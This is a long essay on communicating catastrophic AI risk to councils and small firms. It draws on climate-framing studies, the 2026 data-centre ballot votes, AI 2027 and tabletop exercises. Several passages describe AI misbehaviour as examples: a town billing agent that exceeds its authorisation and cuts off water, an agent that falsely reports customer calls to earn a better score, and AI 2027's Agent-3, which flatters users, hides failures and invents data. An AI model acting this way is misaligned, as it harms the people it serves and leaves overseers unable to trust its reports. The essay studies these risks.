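The comptroller's figures need similar care. Mark Levine, the elected official who oversees the city's finances, told reporters that people do not appreciate "how much this is a New York story", according to City & State (2026). His economists adapted four national scenarios from the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics and added a fifth, "AI Shockwave", themselves. They describe all five as a planning exercise, so anyone who quotes the 110,000 lost jobs should quote the 5% as well.

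Levine's three harmful scenarios have a combined probability of 50%, but half of that comes from "AI Falls Flat", in which AI disappoints and investors decide they have overspent. The stock market then drops by nearly 35%, and the city loses about $9 billion in tax revenue by 2030 compared with the main forecast. In "Job Replacement", which has a 20% probability, the city has roughly 96,000 fewer private-sector jobs in 2030 than in the main forecast.

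Levine's remedy suits all three. He wants the city to build its rainy-day fund up to 16% of annual tax revenue, or $13.5 billion. The fund holds about $2 billion, and a retiree health trust that the city has drawn on before brings the total to 8.5% of tax revenue. A council member who thinks AI is a bubble can support a larger fund as readily as one who expects mass unemployment. This helps win votes for the fund, but a member's vote for it is not evidence of what they think of AI. The fund also would not help anyone regain control of an AI system.

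### What happened when campaigners made climate change local

Climate campaigners have already tried this approach. Researchers use the term "psychological distance" for how far away a danger seems in place and time, how uncertain it seems, and whether it seems to threaten other people. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) found that Britons who saw climate change as closer were more concerned about it. The survey could not show whether seeing it as closer caused the concern, since people who are already worried may notice more local effects. Respondents who expected serious harm in distant developing countries were also more willing to act, which suggests that nearby harm is not the only kind that motivates people.

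Experiments on climate messages have had mixed results. In *Personally Relevant Climate Change*, Scannell and Gifford (2013) gave residents of British Columbia a message about local effects, one about global effects, or none. Those who read the local message reported more engagement with the issue. But in Spence and Pidgeon's *Framing and Communicating Climate Change* (2010), participants judged the effects to be more severe when the message was about distant places. This may be because distant places offer more dramatic examples, as they do for AI.

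A more precise local message can backfire. *Personalized Risk Messaging Can Reduce Climate Concerns* (Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel, 2019) found that telling San Francisco Bay Area residents about the risk of sea-level rise where they lived made them less concerned in some cases, and had no effect on how much they would pay for regional flood defences. Some residents may have been reassured to see on the map that their own street would stay dry. A small-town official might be similarly reassured to learn that the town's only AI tool drafts the newsletter.

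The largest test, *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024), compared eleven brief interventions among more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The one that made climate change feel closer strengthened belief in climate change the most, but only by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most. None of the eleven increased the time participants spent on a tedious task that would fund tree planting.

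Reviews have found little evidence that local framing changes behaviour. Brügger and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Psychological Responses to the Proximity of Climate Change* that local framing had not produced the expected gains in action or policy support in earlier tests. They argued that stressing nearby effects may help, do nothing or backfire, depending on the audience. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) wrote in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change Is Overestimated* that many people already see climate change as close, and that making it seem closer does not reliably lead them to act.

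Local framing may work better for AI than for climate change. Many people have experienced a flood or heatwave, but few have seen an AI agent exceed its instructions, so a first local example might teach them more. However, nobody can estimate the risk of loss of control for a particular town the way a climate scientist can estimate flood risk for a particular street. The climate studies give an advocate modest reason to expect a local message to increase attention and concern, but little reason to expect it to lead to action.

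### The data-centre votes

Even if a local message works, people may act only on the harm it describes. This happened on a large scale in November 2026, when people across the United States voted on local limits to data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI.

Early reports undercounted the restrictive measures that passed. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that, of 45 measures, 33 restrictive ones had passed. Both took their figures from the tracking website Data Centers on the Ballot soon after the vote, when six more measures were ahead and five had no results. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives a later count of 41 local measures on 3 November, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40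 of them.

Other totals differ because the counters compiled their lists differently. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 approved restrictions. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports a full-year tally by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits. The only exception in every count is the town of Harwood, North Dakota.

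Voters mostly objected to living near a data centre or paying for its electricity. In Ohio, which had the most measures, residents talked about rising electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and official secrecy, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he asked people about their problems. In line with these complaints, many measures capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and others required public consent or paused construction.

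Opponents can use a local frame just as well, as they did in the town of Harwood. Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms* that construction of a data centre began there less than a month after the town learned of it, and that residents then proposed a measure requiring extra review of large industrial projects. The mayor defended the data centre as a source of tax revenue, and the chamber of commerce warned that the measure would bring higher taxes and more bureaucracy. About three-quarters of voters, weighing one local consequence against another, rejected it.

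The Ohio campaigners then asked for the same thing on a larger scale. WVXU reports that they are collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment to prohibit large data centres. The amendment would limit where companies can build, but it would not require developers to test a model or prove that people can shut it down. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already looking for smaller projects of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the usual cap.

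Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, raises the objection that a town voting against a server campus is deciding about permits and costs, and that its vote does not imply support for banning superintelligence. That reading is fair, but since the measures were not about superintelligence, the results also do not show that voters would oppose wider rules.

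Concern about jobs may not even affect how people vote. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about employment but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. An office worker who hears that AI threatens clerical jobs may sign up for a course and never write to a legislator.

### Whether local harms create demand for wider rules

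Trippenbach and colleagues accept that people who begin with a local harm may stop there, but argue that their complaints can still create "policy demand". When many groups complain about different harms from the same technology, politicians have a reason to act, and the resulting law can cover more than the original complaints. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security came together as "the environment". They call the comparison a heuristic and do not claim that it predicts what will happen with AI.

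People who argue for starting with harms close to home mainly cite the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. Legislators could respond by requiring safety tests before release and independent audits, imposing legal liability, and protecting whistleblowers. An agency with the power to demand tests for one danger could later demand them for others, including loss of control over AI.

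The weak point in this strategy is the assumption that broader rules will come later. A test of how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager would not show whether a more capable system would evade a shutdown. Someone would have to design that second test and persuade legislators to require it, and by then the parents who campaigned for the first law might have what they wanted. The researchers also warn that a campaign could end with age limits or parental controls, and say that campaigners must deliberately present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules.

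November's election offers some evidence that local anger makes AI more important politically. Engadget cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development, a new federal regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Her timing suggests that she saw a political opportunity. However, the exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so it does not show how many voters had concerns beyond their electricity bills.

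Australia is a better example of the process that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. According to Information Age, the Medicare breach led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and gave the government further reason to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. A harm with few visible consequences added to the pressure for general rules. However, the government has not yet passed that law, and the step from a specific harm to general rules was smaller for officials than for Ohio's voters, because the breach was itself an alignment failure and a rule that prevented it would be a rule about how AI systems behave.

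An advocate who wants a local harm to lead to wider rules should therefore choose one that shares a cause with the larger risk. High electricity bills are a weaker choice because they would still be a problem if every AI system followed its instructions perfectly. Alder Creek's billing agent could cut off 300 homes because it pursued its task in a way nobody had authorised, and a speaker can tell the council in one more sentence that developers have not solved the same problem in far more powerful systems.

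## Stories, explanations and exercises as ways to make the risk understood

A council member can repeat that developers have not solved the billing agent's fault in more powerful systems and still be unable to say what the fault is. Someone who understood the fault could recognize it in a tool the speaker never mentioned. Advocates try to build that understanding through stories, explanations or exercises. Researchers have studied all three, but they have asked people how worried they are far more often than they have tested what people understood.

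### The parts of a policy story

Political scientists who study storytelling often use the Narrative Policy Framework, which divides a policy story into a setting, characters, a plot and a moral. The characters are usually victims, a villain who causes the harm and a hero who promises to end it. The plot connects the characters and explains how one event led to the next. Jones and Crow's *Mastering the art of the narrative* treats the moral as the policy solution the storyteller wants.

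The story of Dana Ruiz's weekend in Alder Creek has a setting (a clerk's office that nobody staffs on Saturdays), victims (the 300 households) and a hero (Dana). It gains a moral only when the speaker asks the council to require a clerk's approval for every shut-off. Many listeners will see the agent as the villain and imagine that it wanted to hurt people. A speaker could instead make the villain the supplier that sold the town an agent with no reliable off switch. The obvious remedy would then be a contract clause instead of an approval rule.

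The plot matters most for understanding because it shows why events happen. Without the agent's second account, Dana's story is about a software fault that she fixed on Saturday morning. Yet *A systematic review of the Narrative Policy Framework* (Policy & Politics, 2025) found that researchers have examined characters consistently and plot much less, so they know more about the effect of heroes and villains than about whether listeners follow a chain of causes.

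Stories may persuade because people who are absorbed in one argue with it less. Picturing the events takes up attention they would otherwise spend on objections, and an event is harder to dispute than a claim. A council member can answer "agents may exceed their permissions" with "ours wouldn't", but has nothing to contradict in a story where Dana's taps go dry. In a 2000 experiment, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story about a child's murder in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers marked fewer passages as seeming false and agreed more with the beliefs the story implied, whether the researchers had labelled it fact or fiction. An advocate may welcome this, but a council member who raises no objections has not necessarily understood more, because objecting is one way people find out what a claim means.

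More recent work suggests that absorption is not the main reason stories change opinions. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that asks people about their circumstances and helps them write a story in which an event disrupts their own lives. In one experiment (1,007 participants), the event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. In the other (894 participants), it was a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read a ready-made story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

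In both experiments, the people who wrote about themselves felt closer to the issue than those who read the ready-made story, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The effect on policy support varied much more, from 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security to 0.16 for science funding. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly 70% of the writers were more supportive than the average reader on satellite security, and about 56% on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger effect on satellites because the subject is less politically divisive, although they also changed the questions between the experiments. In the science-funding experiment, attitudes shifted mainly among people who knew little about the subject. Loss of control is probably as unfamiliar to most local officials as satellite security was to these participants.

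Ashkinaze and colleagues found that feeling close to the issue accounted for much more of the change in attitudes than absorption did, but that analysis is correlational and so suggestive at best. They did not ask participants to explain how an attack on a satellite could disrupt a commute, so the experiments are evidence about closeness and policy support but not about comprehension. They also did not compare a story with a plain explanation. Other researchers emailed both stories and expert information to state legislators, but recorded only whether the legislators engaged with the messages.

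### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a much longer story about the same kind of fault. It narrates the arrival of superhuman AI almost month by month. A fictional US company, OpenBrain, trains systems called Agent-1, Agent-2 and Agent-3, and uses each to speed up work on the next. Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the White House increases its control over the company, and the story later splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

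The scene set in April 2027 shows what a plot can explain. OpenBrain's safety team is trying to make Agent-3 honest, because the system flatters its users, hides evidence of failure and sometimes invents data. As training continues, the team catches it doing these things less often, but nobody can tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. A reader who follows the scene can recognise the bookshop assistant's fault in Agent-3 without a definition.

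Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, rejects the charge that *AI 2027* is science fiction. He told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point, whereas he was trying to predict what would happen. He and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

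In the framework's terms, *AI 2027* has no moral. It states that it is not a recommendation, and its second ending is partly meant to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. It gives a legislator plenty to think about but doesn't propose a bill to support. The main characters, such as company executives and the president, have far more power than a county official, so a speaker in Alder Creek would have to explain how the story relates to the town.

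### When a vivid story misleads

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 how easily people miss this. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations that year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, which cannot be right, because whenever both events happen, the suspension happens. The invasion made the suspension seem more likely by providing a reason for it.

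The same error can make a long scenario very persuasive. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 35% chance of happening, but a reader who finds every step believable may still believe the ending.

The title of *AI 2027* can also mislead a council member who has seen nothing else of it. A note added in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings" explains that, at publication, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Alexander had already suggested, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly.

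Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that vague claims about the future are frustrating and that a concrete forecast lets people check later who was right. They also offered prizes for rival scenarios. This is a fair defence of writing such stories, but it is less useful to a speaker who has time to tell only one. That speaker can at least explain that the story is about an agent that may use access nobody meant to give it, and that the other details could change. The password in an old email could be any security lapse, and the clinic could be a school. It also helps to tell a second, less dramatic story in which an alert goes off on Friday evening, Dana locks the agent out and nobody loses water.

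Listeners also interpret stories through plots they already know, often from films. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk. One named the idea that AI will develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans, "like many movies". A listener with such a film in mind may hear about Dana's second outage and conclude that the agent was angry. Another expert named the focus on rogue AI itself, and thought the danger lay in slow damage to society from things like disinformation and inequality. That expert would see Dana's story as another example of the misconception.

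### Finding out what listeners already believe

*Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2012) starts from the rule that a message about risk should concentrate on what people need to know and don't yet know. A mental model is a person's working idea of how something happens, and it can be wrong in ways that experts never think to correct. If a listener pictures AI risk as a film plot, the speaker can correct that picture only after finding out about it.

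The classic example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Radon decays within days, so a homeowner who keeps more from getting in can largely solve the problem. But some homeowners believed that it contaminated a house permanently, so they saw little point in testing. Better statistics on lung cancer would not have corrected that belief.

Some parliamentarians came to ControlAI's briefings believing that an AI must be conscious or evil to deceive anyone. Researchers could apply the method's five steps to this belief.

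First, the researchers map what experts know. *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, from the same book, recommends an influence diagram, in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. In this case, the diagram shows that developers reward a system for results that look good to a checker, but the checker cannot see everything, so some false reports earn the reward. Training then makes such reports more common. The diagram does not include consciousness or malice as causes.

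The second step is to interview the audience. The interviewer starts with an open question, such as "What could go wrong with the billing agent?", and follows up on whatever the clerk or council member mentions. Asking right away whether the agent would need to be conscious would put the idea in their heads. The interviews are slow, but they are much better than a specialist's guess. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, warn that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and that the error grows with the difference in their backgrounds.

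Next, the researchers compare the interviews with the diagram and look for gaps that would change a decision. A clerk's odd views about machine consciousness are harmless unless they lead to a bad decision, for example if the clerk reasons that a billing agent has no feelings and therefore cannot deceive, so the town can accept its reports as proof of what it did. The researchers can then use a questionnaire to find out how many officials reason this way. Ordinary attitude surveys are less useful because two people can give a risk the same rating for different reasons.

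The fourth step is to write to the gap. For Alder Creek, the result might be very short:

> The agent gets a better score when it reports that it has phoned a customer, and nobody compares its reports with the phone records. It may therefore learn to report calls it never made. The higher score is enough to cause this, even if the agent has no feelings or bad intentions. Checking the phone records before approving a shut-off would show whether the calls were made.

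The last step is to test the passage. Morgan and Fischhoff point out that nobody can know how well a message works without finding out how people interpret it. A new group of officials could read the passage and then consider a different case, in which a supplier says that its hiring tool isn't conscious and so cannot hide its mistakes. Officials who see what is wrong with this argument have understood the passage. The test might also reveal a new misconception, such as the belief that all software lies.

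This is the only one of the three methods that includes a test of comprehension. But it is slow, and a township with a handful of employees won't do it. A state association of local governments could do it once and share the text with all its members.

Drawing the diagram is harder. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) discusses how to adapt the method to emerging technologies. Researchers applying it to catastrophic AI risk would soon run into disputes among their own experts. Most specialists could probably accept the arrows that explain a false phone report, but they would not agree on the arrows that lead from there to human extinction. Honesty would require marking the disputed arrows and telling the council where they begin.

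### Giving a probability that experts dispute

An official who understands the mechanism may still want to know how likely a catastrophe is. In 2026, a council speaker demanded a number. Advocates sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make listeners trust them less. The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* describes five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Labelling a figure as an estimate and giving the range it came from produced the best results.

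*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, found that people noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. Most of that loss came when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of figures. In a larger experiment during the pandemic, with 10,519 people, van der Bles and Schneider found that even a numeric range may slightly reduce trust in a Covid-19 statistic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*).

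People also attach different probabilities to the same words. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Council members who hear of a "real chance" of catastrophe may also each have different odds in mind.

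These experiments on trust are only a rough guide to AI risk. They used figures such as unemployment or Covid-19 cases, where a range shows how far an estimate might be from the true value. When AI specialists give very different probabilities, the range shows how much they disagree. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the average is 5.9%, which none of them believes. Giving the range as "between 1% and 50%" is no better, because a listener may settle on a figure near the middle.

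A speaker can avoid both mistakes by saying who answered, what event and period the question covered, what the middle answer was, and how widely the answers varied. This takes a sentence or two more than giving a single number. It also shows a sceptical council member what to question, which some advocates may not like.

### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, people decide together how to respond to an invented emergency. The best evidence that such exercises can help local officials with an unfamiliar risk comes from four coastal communities in New England. *Role-play Simulations for Climate Change Adaptation Education and Engagement* (Rumore, Schenk and Susskind, 2016) describes role-plays about rising seas and storms held in Wells, Dover, Barnstable and Cranston in 2013.

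Rumore's *Building the Capacity of Coastal Communities to Adapt to Climate Change* describes role-play exercises that took about a year to prepare. Preparation started with local climate projections, continued with interviews of 18 to 20 officials, business owners and others in each community, and ended with an invented town with similar politics, such as "Launton" for Wells, Maine. Every participant received the same description of Launton's problem and a confidential sheet about one of six roles, including a town councillor, the emergency management director and a representative of the chamber of commerce. They had an hour to agree on what the town should do. A facilitator then led a debriefing, in which they dropped their roles and discussed what the exercise meant for their real town.

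More than 500 people took part. The Consensus Building Institute, one of the project's partners, reports in *New England Communities Engage on Climate Risk* that the share of participants concerned or very concerned about the effects of climate change on their town rose from 60% to 78%. The share who thought the risk should be a very significant part of town planning rose from 44% to 61%.

Rumore and colleagues found the largest changes among people who had known or worried least beforehand. Participants also became more confident that their town could do something useful, except those who had started out very confident, who became slightly less so. These people said the exercise had made them realise how hard the job would be. Their drop in confidence may be a better sign of learning than a rise in concern, because they could explain why they had changed their minds.

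The researchers judged understanding mostly from what participants told them, including in 140 interviews four to six weeks later. Many said they had learned how climate change could affect even a small place, or how a town makes decisions about it. These accounts are more informative than a rating of concern, but the researchers report no test with right and wrong answers, and no control group. Participants had agreed to attend, and many would have felt more concerned after talking about floods for an hour in any format. All four communities later began to use the climate projections in planning and zoning, which Rumore and colleagues credit to the whole project rather than the role-plays alone.

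An exercise has to fit the place where people use it. According to a brief from the NERRS Science Collaborative, a coastal research programme, residents of Georgetown County, South Carolina, tried the New England role-plays and said they needed something similar that reflected local conditions. The project team collected local data and wrote a new role-play, which few towns could afford to do for AI.

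### AI exercises with officials

The AI exercises that officials have attended so far provide much weaker evidence. The one that most directly involved a local government took place on 30 January 2025, when the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Fairfax County, Virginia, brought together 911 staff, other public safety officials and AI specialists. According to the group's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response*, participants worked through scenarios in which AI slowed the emergency services or shut them down for long periods. The group's director said the discussions should be a "wake-up call", but the group published no measure of what participants learned.

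In September 2025, researchers in Vancouver did take measurements, at an exercise for academics and practitioners about AI in a fictional election. Participants played officials, technology companies, campaigners and people spreading false claims, and the organisers interrupted them with new events, such as a surge of deepfakes. *Stress-Testing AI Threats to Elections*, by Mathews, Sawyer and colleagues, reports that 27 people in two sessions rated the threat from AI on a five-point scale, and that the average rose from 3.9 to 4.0. With so few people, a change that small could easily be chance, and participants who already rated the threat at almost four could not raise their rating much. The question was about concern, so it could not show whether participants understood the risk better.

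National officials have taken part in more elaborate exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France acted as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had funded its developer. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

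The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they needed to respond. They also concluded that specific advice to the people most exposed was more useful than a broad warning. The researchers report these lessons but no before-and-after scores. Still, a town could easily apply the first lesson by deciding in advance how many homes must lose water before the clerk calls the mayor.

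County staff could practise in a four-day online exercise in August 2026, which CAI's *Cybersecurity tabletop exercise webinar series* advertised with the National Association of Counties. In the scenario, a generative AI tool exposed government data, and participants had to deal with the breach, the press, a union and critical politicians. This is useful training for an office whose staff use free chatbots. But like the European exercises, it was about people misusing a tool, and neither scenario involved an AI system that resisted being shut off.

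If the agent in an exercise about loss of control escapes whatever the players do, they may learn only that the organisers think AI will escape. Rumore and colleagues wrote their role-plays without favouring any one response, and included what scientists did not know. In Alder Creek, some of the players' choices should therefore stop the agent.

The organisers could also easily check whether participants had understood. Before and after the exercise, each participant would write down what to check first if the taps went dry again after Dana had revoked the agent's access. Someone who wrote "the pumps" beforehand and "other accounts the agent may have opened" afterwards has learned how the failure works, whether or not they believe AI could cause human extinction.

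## The case against bringing catastrophic risk to councils and small firms

Some critics would rather Alder Creek did not spend an evening on an escaping AI agent. In October 2026, New York City Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI after industry leaders had warned of extinction. In *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide for people who wanted to testify, the socialist campaign group DSA Tech Action wrote that New Yorkers were already living with AI's harms and had no need to imagine future ones. It suggested that they talk instead about facial recognition, electricity bills and surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing.

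Critics like these make three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that talk of extinction serves AI companies and draws attention away from present harms. The second is that local bodies should concentrate on the AI they buy and the firms they host. The third is that laws aimed only at mass-casualty events leave everyday harms unregulated. A councillor could reject any one of these and accept the other two, and someone who takes extinction seriously could consistently accept the third.

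### The distraction argument

The claim that extinction talk is a distraction became common in 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement that ControlAI now shows to politicians. *Big bang, low bar* quotes at length a *Nature* editorial from that year, which called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later thought the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

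In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives exaggerate a future danger so that present ones look small and only their companies seem able to manage the technology. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe, considers this a better method than the tobacco industry's. In December 1953, the heads of several US cigarette companies met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and other industries later copied them.

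Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. In early 2023, politicians were negotiating the EU's AI Act and talking about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. In March, a group that included Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call went on to observe it. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and seconds later praised voluntary rules designed by US companies. Within months, by his account, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

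The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it would look the same if von der Leyen had wanted lighter rules for economic reasons. He thinks company heads probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, and he does not claim to have found a plan.

If he is right, companies should welcome rules about future dangers and resist rules about the products they sell now. Two hearings in New York allow a rough comparison. At a state hearing in January 2026, none of the industry witnesses fully supported a bill on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that AI company representatives were open to some of the council's suggestions at the city hearing in October, which followed the extinction warnings. However, the contrast may be due to the choice of witnesses. Those in January came from trade associations and a body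 for human-resources managers, while those in October worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

According to the distraction argument, worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms. If this is true of ordinary people, those who have just read about extinction should rate present harms as less serious than those who have not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

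The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. In each experiment, the researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in subject but not tone.

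Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome. They came to think this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

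The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value measures how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, corrected for the 69 hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
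| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
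| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, the seven results for immediate risks should be negative, but six are positive, although only one of those is statistically significant. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

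Advocates usually give the one negative result too little attention. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the likely impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a result that only just misses significance after the correction. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Based on that experiment's figures, the true effect there was probably between a drop of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

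Rating a risk as serious is also different from giving it time. A participant can call every risk serious, but a committee that holds three hearings a year has to leave some out. The participants were members of the public who had just read five headlines, and months of alarming coverage might affect them differently. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure what officials put on an agenda, how long they spend on it or what they fund.

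Hoes was suitably cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but they do not support so strong a conclusion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, interprets them more accurately as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

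### Whether warnings take up officials' time

The evidence about institutions is much thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the premises of the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. But interest in AI of every kind was growing in those years, so attention to hiring tools or facial recognition could have risen less than it would have without the extinction warnings.

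New York City's record weakens the critics' case. The council that held the hearing on AI's dangers has also voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing, one of the subjects DSA Tech Action wanted residents to raise. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* names the sponsor as Julie Menin, the council speaker who called the hearing. A council can therefore do both, but we don't know what else the members and their staff would have done with the time the hearing took, and New York has far more staff than Alder Creek.

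A researcher could measure this by counting the minutes spent on extinction and on everyday harms at the October hearing, then doing the same for AI hearings at which nobody had warned of extinction. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) provides a full transcript of the October hearing, which lasted just over ten hours, and shows how long each of the 106 speakers talked. Comparing the bills and budgets of the following year would be more useful, because they matter more than the hearings.

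### What officials would discuss instead

The critics have a detailed alternative agenda. Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that opposes the concentration of power in large technology companies, presented one version to Philadelphia City Council's technology committee in October 2025. Finn (2025), in *Public Policymaking on AI*, did not mention extinction. Finn told the committee to begin with the problem a department is trying to solve and ask whether technology is the right answer, because suppliers tend to start with a product and then look for a problem it might solve. Finn also said companies should have to prove that a product does no harm before the city uses it.

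Most of this agenda concerns contracts. A city often buys software under a master agreement that covers whatever the supplier sells, so the supplier can add an AI feature to a program staff already use without anyone at the city deciding to buy AI. Finn wants contracts to block new AI features until the city has evaluated them. The city should also know which other companies' technology is inside a product, keep control of residents' data, have a say over changes, and be able to suspend use. Finn wants the council to restrict or ban automated systems for the highest-stakes decisions, including those about benefits, housing, policing and parole. Philadelphia had already barred landlords in 2024 from using the RealPage algorithm to set rents.

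The same hearing showed how little a council may know about its own government's AI. Metro Philadelphia reported that the mayor's officials had few answers about surveillance and that nobody from the police department testified. When the committee's chair asked whether the city would use AI to help federal immigration agents, the mayor's lawyer said they would get back to her. Transparency rules may not fix this. Finn pointed out that Boston and New York require reports on surveillance technology, but the reports are often late or incomplete and have not meaningfully reduced the technology's use. A critic could reasonably say that a council should find out what AI its police department uses before it considers superintelligence.

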